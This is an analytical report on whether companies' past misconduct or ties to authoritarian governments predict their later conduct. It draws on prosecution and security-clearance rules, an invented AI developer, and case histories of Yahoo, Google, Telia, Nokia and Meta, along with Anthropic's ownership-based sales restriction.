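*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compares American public companies that settled federal criminal cases through agreements between 2003 and 2018 with those that pleaded guilty, a comparison missing from Public Citizen's count. Most repeat offenders had settled through agreements. But once the analysis allowed for other differences, companies with agreements were less likely than those that pleaded guilty to face another prosecution or SEC action over their accounts. They were more likely, however, to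 violate federal, state and local regulations afterwards.

These results are easier to reconcile if a company can reform in some respects and not others. An agreement often requires a compliance programme and an outside monitor, which may prevent the offences prosecutors watch for without changing other behaviour. Prosecutors may also offer agreements to companies they already expect to behave, or be reluctant to prosecute a company they have just spared. That reluctance is less likely to distort the data on regulatory violations, which come from many agencies, and those data are less favourable to the agreements.

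### What the 10–20% figure means

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that 10–20% of major corporate criminal resolutions involve repeat offenders. Public Citizen found a similar share, with 38 repeat offenders holding 78 of 535 agreements, or 15%. Its *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) also gives 15% as the repeat-offender share of agreements with large corporations.

The 15% figure is a share of settlements, so it is not the chance that a company with a record will offend again. Public Citizen's 78 agreements include the first one signed by each of 38 companies. Without those, only 40 agreements, or about 7% of the total, went to a company that already had one. If each of the other 457 agreements went to a different company, there would be 495 companies in all, and 38 of them, or about 8%, faced a new federal criminal case by 2019. That is a minimum for the eventual reoffending rate,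 because some companies had signed only recently and prosecutors do not detect every crime.

To judge from either percentage whether a record is a warning sign, one also has to know what share of comparable companies without a new offence have a record. The table uses a hypothetical group of 2,000 large companies, of which 100 settle a criminal case over some period, and 15 of those 100 already had a record. It shows how the conclusion changes with the share of the other 1,900 that also had one. All the figures except the 15% are invented.

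| Share of the other 1,900 with a record | Chance of a new case, with a record | Chance of a new case, without a record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% (15 of 110) | 4.5% (85 of 1,890) | 3 |
| 15% | 5% (15 of 300) | 5% (85 of 1,700) | 1 |
| 30% | 2.6% (15 of 585) | 6.0% (85 of 1,415) | 0.5 |

The 15% figure is consistent with a past record tripling the odds of a new case, halving them, or making no difference. A record could lower the odds because companies under a monitor may behave better than those that prosecutors have never looked at.

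The missing share depends heavily on what counts as a record. *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 50 of the largest American corporations, which averaged 12 violations a year. All 50 reoffended within five years. If any regulatory penalty counts, practically every company of that size has a record, so having one doesn't distinguish one company from another. Size matters here because 36 of Public Citizen's 38 repeat offenders have appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Federal criminal settlements are rarer than regulatory penalties, so a record of one could be much more informative. Nearly 85% of the 3,385 American companies almost never faced a case, which also suggests this, although it doesn't measure the missing share.

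Better data would settle much of this, but the US government does not measure how much corporate crime takes place. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a law review article by Lund and Sarin on whether such crime has risen, had to use three indirect measures, which Shirley lists as banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumer complaints and whistleblower complaints. The *Corporate Crime Database Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2025, would create a federal database covering administrative, civil and criminal cases.

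### Character and circumstance

Situationists in psychology doubt that character is a good basis for prediction. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits such as honesty poorly predict what someone will do in a particular situation. The correlations he reviewed between measures of a trait and a specific act were seldom above about 0.3, so the trait usually accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in behaviour. On this view, a person who cheats on expenses may be scrupulous with friends, and an observer learns more from the temptations and checks a person faces than from the person's character.

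Research on companies gives this view some support. Kluin and colleagues conclude that when a company operates may matter as much as which company it is, because laws, enforcement and economic conditions change. Offending also varies between industries and tends to rise when profits are poor. Shirley cites a 2023 study which found that companies under an outside monitor committed fewer regulatory violations during their probation and more after it ended. The change in supervision is a more natural explanation than a change of character.

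The standard reply is that a single act is a poor measure of anything. Psychologists such as Seymour Epstein argued that people look much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions, because the accidents of each occasion cancel out. If behaviour on any two occasions has a correlation of r, then the correlation between the average of n occasions and the average of n others is:

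nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.56 between averages of five acts and 0.83 between averages of 20. Mischel was therefore right that one act only weakly predicts another, and his critics were right that a long record predicts average behaviour much better. The formula assumes that each act adds separate information about the same disposition, which 20 violations found in one inspection would not do.

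Behaviour is also more consistent across similar situations. Mischel later argued that people have stable "if–then" patterns, so that someone may reliably give way to a superior but stand up to a rival. An organisation that has repeatedly yielded to a government over censorship will probably do so again if that government asks. Those episodes are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a safety problem in its own product.

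The strongest situationist claims still go too far. Executives' convictions for driving and other offences outside work predicted corporate fraud, although the situations have little in common. Davidson and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Fisman and Miguel of United Nations diplomats in New York. Although the diplomats all parked in the same city, the number of tickets they left unpaid was related to corruption and law enforcement in their home countries. People evidently carry some habits and norms from one situation to another, but not enough for a single act to reliably predict later conduct.

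### From law-breaking to lawful ties

Nearly all of this research concerns people and companies that broke a law or regulation, whereas most ties to authoritarian states are lawful. The findings on reoffending apply fairly directly to a bank that moves money for a government under sanctions, because the bank has committed an offence. They apply much less well to a company that sells shares to a Gulf fund with the knowledge of the company's own government. Davidson and colleagues attribute their main result to disregard for the law and a lack of self-control, and accepting a legal investment after long deliberation doesn't suggest either trait.

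Another part of their study shows that lawful behaviour can still be informative. They recorded whether executives owned luxury goods, defined as cars that cost more than $75,000, boats over 25 feet long and homes worth more than twice the local average. They found no sign that executives who owned these goods were more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their companies were. In the matched sample, the yearly probability that the SEC would name someone other than the chief executive was 94% lower under a chief executive who owned no such goods, and the probability of an honest but serious accounting error was about 41% lower. The researchers attribute this to frugal chief executives keeping tighter control of their companies.

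So a lawful choice predicted misconduct by other people, for a reason few would have guessed from the choice. Ties to authoritarian states could work similarly. A company that accepts such money might be no more dishonest than its competitors but check its partners' conduct less carefully, or it might not differ from them. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies that accepted offers from authoritarian states with similar companies that declined them, and record which ones kept promises that went against their interests.

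## How do prosecutors and security agencies weigh a record of misconduct or foreign ties?

Prosecutors and security officials have to decide how much weight to give a company's record or a person's foreign ties without waiting for better research. They have written rules for this, and an outsider judging an AI company can borrow much of the reasoning. Prosecutors generally give a record less weight as it ages, while security officials are more concerned with whether a foreign tie still gives someone leverage over the person.

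### The Justice Department's discounts

When American prosecutors have evidence of a corporate crime, the company's record affects whether they bring charges, settle or take no action. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, told them how to weigh that record in a 2022 memorandum, *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should consider earlier criminal, civil and regulatory cases at home and abroad, but give the most weight to recent US criminal cases and to misconduct involving the same staff or managers as the current case.

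A criminal case counts for less if the company resolved it more than ten years before the conduct now under investigation. For civil and regulatory cases the limit is five years. Monaco reasons that old conduct may reveal less about the company's present culture, controls and appetite for risk. Prosecutors count the years from the resolution to the new misconduct, even if they discover that misconduct later. If a company settled a criminal case in 2010, offended again in 2016 and came under investigation in 2024, the gap is six years, so the ten-year limit does not reduce the settlement's weight.

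Prosecutors discount other companies' misconduct for similar reasons. A sister company with its own managers and compliance staff may have broken the law for reasons that don't apply to the company under investigation. A buyer that brings a troubled firm into an effective compliance programme and fixes the root cause of its misconduct has made a repeat less likely. Discounting the acquired firm's record also makes practical sense, because well-run companies would avoid buying badly run ones if they inherited the whole record.

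Monaco let prosecutors count repeated misconduct even outside the time limits, because it may mean that a company lacks basic safeguards. She also told them to compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with similar companies in that industry.

These rules are now in the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for prosecutors, in a section of *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations* last updated in May 2024. Prosecutors must also consider whether the earlier conduct came before, during or after the conduct in the new case, which helps them avoid mistaking two overlapping offences for a relapse. Misconduct at an acquired firm gets minimal weight once the buyer has corrected the firm's problems. It gets none if the buyer found the misconduct while examining the purchase, reported it voluntarily, cooperated and corrected it. The department's *Promoting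 Corporate Criminal Accountability* gives the buyer 180 days from the closing date to report the misconduct and a year to finish correcting it.

The Manual gives no data to support the ten- and five-year limits, so they are best read as guesses based on experience. The emphasis on management has better support, since companies in antitrust cases offended less after replacing their chief executive.

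### What a record costs a company

The size of a fine gives some idea of how heavily prosecutors weigh a record. Federal sentencing guidelines set a range, and prosecutors often start at the bottom of it for companies with no record and higher for repeat offenders. The Department of Justice's *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement* gives two examples. Prosecutors started at the 75th percentile of the range for ABB, a Swiss engineering group with several earlier criminal cases, including two for foreign bribery, and at the 5th percentile for Trafigura, a commodity trader with one old guilty plea.

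If the range for a fine were $100 million to $200 million, a company with no record would start at $100 million, one with Trafigura's record at $105 million and one with ABB's at $175 million. Prosecutors then reduce the fine if the company cooperates and fixes the problem. They took only 10% off Trafigura's fine because its response was slow and reactive, but 40% off the software company SAP's because it responded promptly. In this hypothetical case, a company with Trafigura's record and SAP's reduction would pay $63 million, while one with no record and Trafigura's reduction would pay $90 million. How a company behaves after it discovers a problem can therefore matter much more than an old plea.

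Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, bribed a Qatari official and, in an overlapping period, defrauded the US government over prices. Prosecutors settled both cases without a conviction because the schemes were very different and involved different people. But they started each fine above the bottom of the range, reasoning that several unrelated schemes can point to a wider failure of culture or controls.

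These fines partly reflect what prosecutors think a company deserves, so they are not simply forecasts of its conduct. Prosecutors have wide discretion in applying the rules. The Manual discourages repeated settlements without a conviction, and in 2023 the Department of Justice made the telecommunications company Ericsson plead guilty and pay more than $206 million for breaching an earlier agreement. In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had also breached an earlier agreement, and demanded a guilty plea. But a judge rejected the proposed plea deal, and in 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for payments and new promises.

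### The policies of 2025 and 2026

Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, prosecutors would decline to prosecute a company that reported its own misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right, unless there were aggravating circumstances. An earlier criminal case counted as aggravating only if it was less than five years old, involved similar misconduct and concerned the same entity.

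In March 2026 the Department of Justice replaced this with a policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. An earlier criminal case now counts as aggravating if it falls "either within the last five years or otherwise based on similar misconduct", in the wording quoted in Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. That law firm and another, Covington, in *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), both read the policy as setting no time limit on similar misconduct. But Covington says a recent case must also involve similar misconduct, whereas the wording Paul, Weiss quotes seems to cover a recent conviction for something quite different.

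Prosecutors can still decline a case that has an aggravating circumstance after weighing that circumstance against the company's response. The Manual's discounts for older misconduct also still apply to charging decisions generally. On October 1, 2026, the department's National Fraud Enforcement Division told its prosecutors to follow both the Manual's principles and the 2026 policy, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*.

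The directive also names ten factors that deserve "great weight", listed in Mondaq's *DOJ Raises The Stakes On Corporate Fraud Enforcement*. The first is managers' knowledge or involvement. Others include concealment, conduct lasting three years or more and sending US dollars abroad to support foreign adversaries. A company's past record is not among the ten, but prosecutors may weigh other factors too.

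### Security clearances

Officials who grant security clearances, which allow a person to see classified information, predict future conduct more directly. They follow 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. Under Guideline J, on criminal conduct, the passage of time counts in an applicant's favour, much as it does for companies. Berry Legal's *Criminal Conduct and Security Clearance Cases* describes an applicant whose domestic violence charges had been dismissed. Five years without similar misconduct helped to resolve the concern.

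Guideline B, on foreign influence, can apply to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. Officials ask whether a foreign tie divides the person's loyalty or exposes them to manipulation, pressure or coercion. Contact with relatives, friends or business associates abroad can raise a concern if it creates a heightened risk of this. So can a large financial interest in a foreign country or foreign-owned business, or a failure to report a contact when required. Officials also consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets.

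An applicant can answer the concern by showing that the tie is unlikely to force a choice between the foreign interest and the United States. It helps if the contact is casual and infrequent, if the applicant reported it promptly, or if the money involved is too small to serve as leverage. Deep and long-standing loyalties in the United States can also outweigh a foreign tie.

Guideline B does not list the passage of time as a mitigating condition, but time matters indirectly because contacts lapse and people sell their investments. Suppose one applicant worked for a foreign state's oil company ten years ago and has no remaining contacts or money in that country. Another has never worked abroad but keeps most of her savings in property there. The second applicant may raise the greater concern, even though nothing suggests she is dishonest.

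Officials finish with a "whole-person" judgement that weighs everything favourable and unfavourable. They consider how serious and recent any conduct was, whether it was voluntary, the person's age and motives, any lasting change in behaviour, and the likelihood of pressure or recurrence. This lets them allow for unusual circumstances, but two officials can reach different judgements on the same facts.

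The directive also requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. They can therefore refuse someone who is probably trustworthy, because a leak could do far more harm than having to hire someone else. A critic who applies the same caution to an AI company may reasonably decide not to rely on it, but that decision doesn't show that the company is probably unreliable.

Companies that do classified work face a similar test of foreign ownership, control or influence. A company with a foreign shareholder can often keep its clearance by limiting the shareholder's power. If the shareholder has a minority stake and no right to appoint a director, a board resolution excluding the shareholder from classified matters may be enough. A majority owner may have to give most of its control to American citizens whom the government has approved. The owner can still profit from the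 company, so the test is mainly about who can direct the company or get access to classified information.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic adopted a rule that treats ownership as a predictor of how its customers might behave. It already refused to serve China and certain other places, but companies based there were using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. *Updating Restrictions of Sales to Unsupported Regions* extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

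Anthropic's main reason was that the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It argued that companies would find this hard to resist whatever their staff wanted, so it was inferring how much leverage the state had over them rather than judging their character. It also feared that such customers would help foreign armed forces and intelligence services, or use Claude's outputs to train rival models.

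An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the rule also hinders competitors, so the lost revenue is less clear evidence that the company acted on principle.

Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, gave the company's anti-China statements as a major reason for leaving and objected to its description of China as an "adversarial nation". His complaint was mostly about the language, but the ownership test also has problems. It bars a subsidiary with a passive Chinese parent even if no official has ever contacted the subsidiary. A company with a 30% Chinese shareholder may be under much more pressure if that shareholder is its only source of money. The wider wording about control could cover the second case, but outsiders can't easily see how Anthropic applies it. But a fixed percentage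 is predictable and easy to check, and the US Treasury uses a similar 50% test for companies whose owners are under sanctions.

The rule is also selective. The Gulf monarchies are not among the unsupported regions, so a company wholly owned by the Emirati state can still be a customer. If the concern is that an authoritarian government can compel the companies under it, that applies in Abu Dhabi too. Anthropic can answer that China is the greater threat, a distinction clearance officials would recognise. But that answer justifies a rule about China, not a general rule about authoritarian ownership, and Anthropic's own Gulf investors give critics reason to suspect that it left the Gulf out for convenience. Anthropic could fairly point out that a minority shareholder has less power than a majority owner, but having adopted the rule, it can't credibly argue that ownership is irrelevant.

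### Seven criteria and an invented company

Not every institution uses all of these criteria, but together their rules suggest seven questions to ask about a past tie.

| Criterion | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | How long ago did it end? | People, controls and incentives change |
| Same people | Are those responsible still in charge? | They may make the same choice again |
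| Similarity | How close is it to the conduct being forecast? | Behaviour is steadier across similar situations |
| Gravity | How much harm did it do, and did senior managers know? | Leaders who accepted serious harm may do so again |
| Repetition | Did it happen more than once? | A single act may be an accident of circumstance |
| Repair | Did the organisation fix the cause? | The old reason for the conduct may be gone |
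| Continuing dependence | Can the other party still apply pressure? | Pressure can work on honest people |

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield sold face-recognition software in 2015 to an authoritarian state's interior ministry, which used it to find and arrest protesters. The contract expired in 2018, and the sales director who negotiated it is now Larkfield's chief executive. In 2022 Larkfield bought a small firm that had built a censorship filter for another government, and soon discontinued the filter and dismissed the managers responsible. Since 2025 a fund belonging to the first state has held 6% of Larkfield's shares, and a data centre in that state has supplied a third of the company's computing power.

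An observer in late 2026 wants to know whether Larkfield would build surveillance tools for that state again, and whether it would keep a public promise to hold back any model that fails an outside safety test.

She would at first discount the contract, because it was lawful and ended eight years ago. But the person who negotiated it now runs the company, which restores much of its weight. The contract is also almost identical to the surveillance work she is trying to forecast, and under the Justice Department's 2026 approach close similarity can outweigh age. It is much less similar to breaking a safety promise, because the two share only a willingness to put revenue ahead of preventing harm to other people.

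The arrests make the surveillance contract serious if the sales director knew or should have known how the ministry would use the software. The record does not yet show a pattern, because another firm made the censorship filter and Larkfield removed both the product and the people behind it. Larkfield did less about its own surveillance contract, which it let expire. That is weaker evidence of change than cancelling the contract, adopting a rule against such sales or turning down a later offer.

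The remaining concern is Larkfield's dependence on the government. With a 6% stake and no board seat, the government can't direct the company, but it could seriously threaten it by shutting down a third of its computing power. The government might well use that threat to get surveillance software. It has less obvious reason to care whether Larkfield delays a model, apart from wanting its shares to rise in value.

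The observer should therefore worry about surveillance, mainly because of the chief executive and the data centre. She has only slight reason to doubt the safety promise, and would learn more from how Larkfield has treated earlier ones. If the chief executive left and Larkfield moved its computing elsewhere, she could infer fairly little from the 2015 contract about surveillance or the safety promise.

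### What outsiders can't find out

The observer knows all this about Larkfield only because the example supplies it. Prosecutors ask a company for a list of its criminal cases from the last ten years and any pending investigations it knows of. They can subpoena documents, and a company that wants credit for cooperating must identify everyone involved in the misconduct. Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire, and investigators then check the answers. Lying deliberately on the questionnaire is a crime.

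Journalists and researchers have no such powers. They can often establish when a contract ended and how closely it resembles a new one, but they will find it harder to learn who approved it, whether the company fixed the cause of the problem, or what the host government may do under a data-centre agreement. Evidence of a fix is especially likely to come from the company itself.

Clearance officials can hold a refusal to answer against an applicant, because applicants have a duty to answer. A company's silence is harder to interpret, since commercial contracts are usually confidential and even a reliable company may keep them private. Silence is more informative if an observer asks every leading developer the same questions and only one declines to answer.

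## What did technology companies do after their earlier dealings with authoritarian governments?

Yahoo, Google, Telia, Nokia and Meta all had dealings with authoritarian governments that later became public. In most of these cases, business opportunity and outside pressure explain what the company did next better than the earlier dealings do.

### Yahoo and the Shi Tao case

In 2004 Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist, used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the government's instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo's Chinese subsidiary gave the police information that identified him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

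In February 2006 Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, told Congress that the company had not known what the investigation was about when it gave the data to the Chinese police. According to eWeek's *Yahoo Counsel Denies Misleading House Committee*, documents released in 2007 by the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, showed that the police had told Yahoo the case concerned state secrets, a charge often used against dissidents. Callahan had learned of his mistake later in 2006, and JURIST's *Yahoo! exec apologizes for giving Congress false information on China data handover* (2007) reports that he apologised for not telling the committee. Lantos (2007), the committee's chairman, said that Callahan had given false information but did not accuse him of perjury.

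Yahoo defended itself at the November 2007 hearing by saying it could not ask its employees in China to refuse lawful demands, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! defends China user data handover at US House hearing* (2007). This was a fair point, since the employees might have gone to prison. But Yahoo had given the Chinese police that leverage by keeping the data and the staff within their reach. Yahoo's failure to correct its testimony is harder to excuse, because Chinese officials were not forcing it to mislead Congress.

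Yahoo settled with the prisoners' families a week after the hearing. In 2008 it joined Google, Microsoft, human rights groups, investors and academics in founding the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose member companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments make demands. When Yahoo expanded in Vietnam, it ran the service from Singapore so that Vietnamese police would have less power over it, which dealt with the cause of the Shi Tao case. Yahoo had few chances to repeat its conduct in China, because it had handed its Chinese business to Alibaba in 2005.

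Yahoo's later handling of American requests was less consistent. In 2007 and 2008 it fought a secret surveillance order in court, and gave in only after it lost and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. In 2015, according to unnamed former employees who spoke to Reuters, it complied with another secret order by building software that searched all its users' incoming email. Jerry Yang, the chief executive who had faced Congress, had left the post in 2009, and Reuters' sources said that Marissa Mayer, chief executive from 2012, complied partly because she expected to lose in court. Yahoo called the report misleading. These cases are evidence of how firmly Yahoo protected its users after promising to do so, although they involved a democracy rather than an authoritarian state.

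### How the Global Network Initiative checks its members

Assessors for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) examine each company every two to three years. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles "with improvement over time" (*The Assessment Toolkit*, 2025). The 2021/22 round covered eleven companies, including Google, Meta, Nokia, Telia and Yahoo. The assessors carried out 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases (*GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023).

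Assessment by the Global Network Initiative (GNI) is more scrutiny than most corporate promises receive, but a company can pass without having kept every promise, because GNI judges whether it is making an effort and improving. The assessors' full reports are confidential. Companies also help to judge one another, since GNI's board includes members such as Nokia.

In 2016 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) found all five companies in that round compliant, including Yahoo and Facebook (now Meta). Reuters reported on Yahoo's email searches that October. In November The New York Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that Facebook had built a tool to suppress posts in particular countries to help it enter China. If both reports are right, the assessors either missed these projects or did not fail the companies over them. They had little chance of finding the email searches, because American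 law prevented companies from disclosing secret orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had left GNI in 2013 over that problem.

Like a tie that every competitor shares, a pass that every company receives can't help an observer to rank them.

### Google's return to a project it had renounced

Google launched its censored Chinese search service in 2006. It told users when it had removed results, and it kept Gmail's servers out of China so that police could not demand emails from its local staff, as they had from Yahoo's. In January 2010, after hackers in China had targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, Google announced it would stop censoring its results. It soon began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

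Google had about a third of the Chinese search market at the time, so its refusal was costly and should raise an observer's opinion of the company. Yet Google returned to censored search in 2017, when it began developing Dragonfly. SiliconANGLE's *Google has abandoned Project Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China* (2019) describes the plan as an Android app that would comply with China's censorship rules. Dragonfly would also have verified users' real names, according to TechNode (2019). Google was therefore preparing to collect the kind of identifying data that it had taken care to keep away from the Chinese police in 2006.

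Sergey Brin, the co-founder who had pushed hardest for Google's withdrawal from China, moved to its parent company in 2015, when Sundar Pichai became Google's chief executive. The number of internet users in China doubled, from 384 million at the end of 2009 to 772 million at the end of 2017. The refusal was good evidence about the people who made it and what they gave up, but by 2017 Google had a different chief executive and more to gain in China.

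In August 2018, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest. The Intercept later reported that Google's privacy staff had complained that information was kept from them, and that the engineers then lost access to search data they needed. Google shelved the project that December, according to City AM's *Google terminates Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China*. Google had worked on Dragonfly secretly for more than a year and stopped within months of it becoming public, which suggests that exposure and staff pressure mattered more than the leaders' consciences.

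Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, its censored search app for China. When a reporter asked whether that ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson would say only that Google had "no plans" for one, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated” The Chinese Search App Dragonfly*. Google is not known to have revived the project, but it could make new plans later without breaking its word.

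### Telia's bribes and its departure

Telia, a Swedish telecommunications company, is the only one of the five companies whose tie was a proven crime. It and its Uzbek subsidiary admitted paying about $331 million in bribes, mostly between 2007 and 2010, to a relative of a high-ranking Uzbek official, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telia Company AB and Its Uzbek Subsidiary Enter Into a Global Foreign Bribery Resolution*. OCCRP's *Telia to Pay US$ 965 Million to Resolve Karimova Bribery Case* (2017) identifies the relative as Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of Uzbekistan's late president. Telia disguised the bribes as fees for lobbying and consulting that never took place, according to the SEC's *Telecommunications Company Paying $965 Million For FCPA Violations* (2017).

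Some Telia managers still considered arranging another bribe in late 2012, after Swedish journalists had reported the earlier payments and both prosecutors and the company had begun investigating. The company changed more clearly in 2013, when its chief executive resigned and it appointed a new chair and chief executive. In September 2015 the new leaders announced that Telia would leave its Eurasian markets.

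Telia's settlement came two years after it decided to leave, so it can't have caused that decision, although the criminal investigation probably did. Telia paid $965 million, almost three times the value of the bribes, and promised strict internal controls and continued cooperation. The Department of Justice took 25% off the lowest fine in the guideline range for Telia's cooperation and corrective measures, but gave no larger discount because the company had not reported itself. Swedish courts later acquitted three former executives, finding that prosecutors had not shown that Karimova held a position covered by Swedish bribery law at the time.

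In 2012 Swedish television reported that Telia's companies gave security services in several former Soviet states direct access to their networks. Telia kept its promise to leave the region, selling its last business there, in Moldova, in 2020. Its departure did not clearly help the people who used its networks, because in 2018 it had sold its Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek operators to those states or to companies they controlled.

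Its cleaner record since then is also hard to interpret. The company has better controls and different managers, but it no longer needs favours from an Uzbek regulator, so the record does not show whether it would refuse to pay for such favours if it needed them again.

### Nokia in Iran and Russia

Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture that Nokia later took over completely, supplied what it called "very basic surveillance" capabilities to Iran's state telecoms company in 2008 (Fildes, 2010, *MEPs condemn Nokia Siemens 'surveillance tech' in Iran*). The equipment included a monitoring centre, which lets the authorities record and analyse intercepted communications. According to EUobserver's *EU company admits blame for sale of phone-snooping gadgets to Iran*, the authorities used the technology to track down dissidents during the protests after the 2009 election.

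The joint venture Nokia Siemens Networks stopped its monitoring-centre work in Iran and sold that whole line of business in 2009. It told the European Parliament in 2010 that it should have understood the problems in Iran better beforehand. That September it promised not to supply monitoring centres to any country again (Nokia Siemens Networks, 2010). There is no known breach of this promise, but it was easy to keep because the company had already sold the business. The buyer continued the work under another name, which limited how much the sale helped dissidents.

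In its human rights policy, Nokia (2016) said it would give network operators "passive" interception, the built-in capacity to pass communications to the authorities where the law requires it. It said it would not take part in "active" surveillance, such as storing or analysing what the authorities intercept. The campaign group Access Now welcomed the policy in *Nokia revamps human rights policy, pledging to avoid “active surveillance”*, but wanted Nokia to define these terms in the policy and add a plan for compensating victims.

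Nokia was already returning to Iran when it published the policy. It had signed a memorandum with a group of Iranian internet firms a month earlier, in September 2016, according to the Financial Tribune. In 2017 it supplied network equipment to Iran's main mobile operators. It retreated when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement, citing American sanctions, according to Developing Telecoms' *Nokia steps back from Iran after US pulls out of sanctions deal*. Selling ordinary network equipment did not break the promise about monitoring centres, but the course of Nokia's business in Iran suggests that sanctions influenced it more than what happened in 2009.

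The dispute about Russia depends on the same distinction between active and passive surveillance. In March 2022 The New York Times reported on internal documents about SORM, the system Russia's security services use to intercept calls and internet traffic. The documents described Nokia's work with Russian companies to plan and troubleshoot SORM's connection to the network of MTS, the country's largest mobile operator. Nokia (2022) called the article misleading and denied that it made, installed or serviced SORM equipment. It acknowledged that its products had to be able to connect to such equipment, but said that other companies supplied the equipment and operators were responsible for it.

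The Times did not claim that Nokia built the interception equipment, and Nokia did not deny that its networks could connect to it, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Nokia only provided the connection, it kept to its rule about active surveillance. But the 2016 policy also promised that Nokia would try to prevent sales where it saw "a significant potential" for its products to infringe human rights. The work is much harder to reconcile with that promise, because Russia's treatment of its opposition was publicly known.

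On April 12, 2022, seven weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Nokia announced that it would leave Russia. It had already suspended deliveries. Nokia told investors in the announcement's headline that there would be "no impact to financial outlook" (Nokia, 2022), so leaving was not a great sacrifice.

Nokia now reviews risky sales before it agrees to them, and its page *Human rights* gives examples. In one, a government in an "extreme risk" country wanted a private network with an enhanced surveillance feature. Nokia approved the sale on condition that the customer kept to the agreed use and that any material change triggered a new review. The example shows that the reviewers consider the specific use rather than banning sales to whole countries. But Nokia names neither the country nor the customer, so outsiders can't check whether the conditions were met.

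### Meta's attempt to enter China

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, spent years trying to get the site back into the country, and the company developed a tool for suppressing posts, which The New York Times described in 2016. The Times found no sign that Facebook had offered the tool to the Chinese authorities.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on Facebook's global policy until the company dismissed her in 2017, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said Facebook had worked closely with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools, had been willing to give it access to users' data, and had removed the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese critic of the government who lived in the United States, under pressure from Beijing. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said its interest in China had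 been public for years and it did not operate its services there. Facebook said it had removed Guo's account because he had published other people's personal information.

Parts of this are well established. Zuckerberg openly wanted to enter China, and in 2019 he said the two sides had never agreed on terms and that China had never let the company in. The claims about user data and the motive for removing Guo's account depend more on Wynn-Williams and the documents she relied on. She had inside knowledge, but she was also in a legal dispute with Meta and had just published a critical memoir.

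In 2019 Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook would not build data centres in countries with a record of violating rights such as privacy and free expression, even if that meant losing access to some markets. In 2020 state-owned telecoms companies in Vietnam slowed Facebook's traffic until it agreed to block more posts that the government considered illegal. Facebook confirmed that it had agreed, and argued that this kept the service available to millions of people. It had not broken its promise about data centres, but it had accepted political censorship to stay in a valuable market, which is close to what critics feared it would do in China.

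Meta does not operate in China, but advertisers based there, many of them selling to customers abroad, brought in $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. This gives Beijing some potential leverage over Meta, although using it would hurt Chinese exporters.

Meta is the only one of the five companies whose leader never changed. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and made the important decisions in both periods. The similarity between Meta's plans for China and its conduct in Vietnam is therefore better evidence about him than Dragonfly is about the people who took Google out of China.

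### Did the earlier tie explain what came next?

If an earlier tie reveals something unusual about a company, that company should behave worse afterwards than others with the same opportunities. Iran provides a rough test. When sanctions eased in 2016, Vodafone, Telecom Italia and AT&T also rushed to make deals there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran opens for telecoms connections*, so Nokia's history in Iran isn't needed to explain its return. Similarly, VimpelCom, another telecoms company, admitted conspiring to pay the same Uzbek official more than $114 million, and the Department of Justice linked a third company to such payments. Entering that market without paying a bribe seems to have required unusual restraint.

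Commercial incentives don't fully explain how companies acted. Google and Microsoft both saw the potential of the Chinese search market, but after 2010 Microsoft continued to run a censored version of Bing there while Google stayed out. Google's position also changed after its leadership changed. Incentives seem to determine which opportunities tempt a company, but its leaders have some freedom in how to respond.

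Outside pressure best explains when companies stopped these dealings. Prosecutors were investigating Telia before it decided to leave Eurasia, Google's Dragonfly project ended after journalists exposed it, and American sanctions halted Nokia's new business in Iran. The Chinese government kept Facebook out by never approving its entry. Only Google's withdrawal from China in 2010 looks like a large sacrifice that no government or court demanded, and even that followed an attack on Google's systems.

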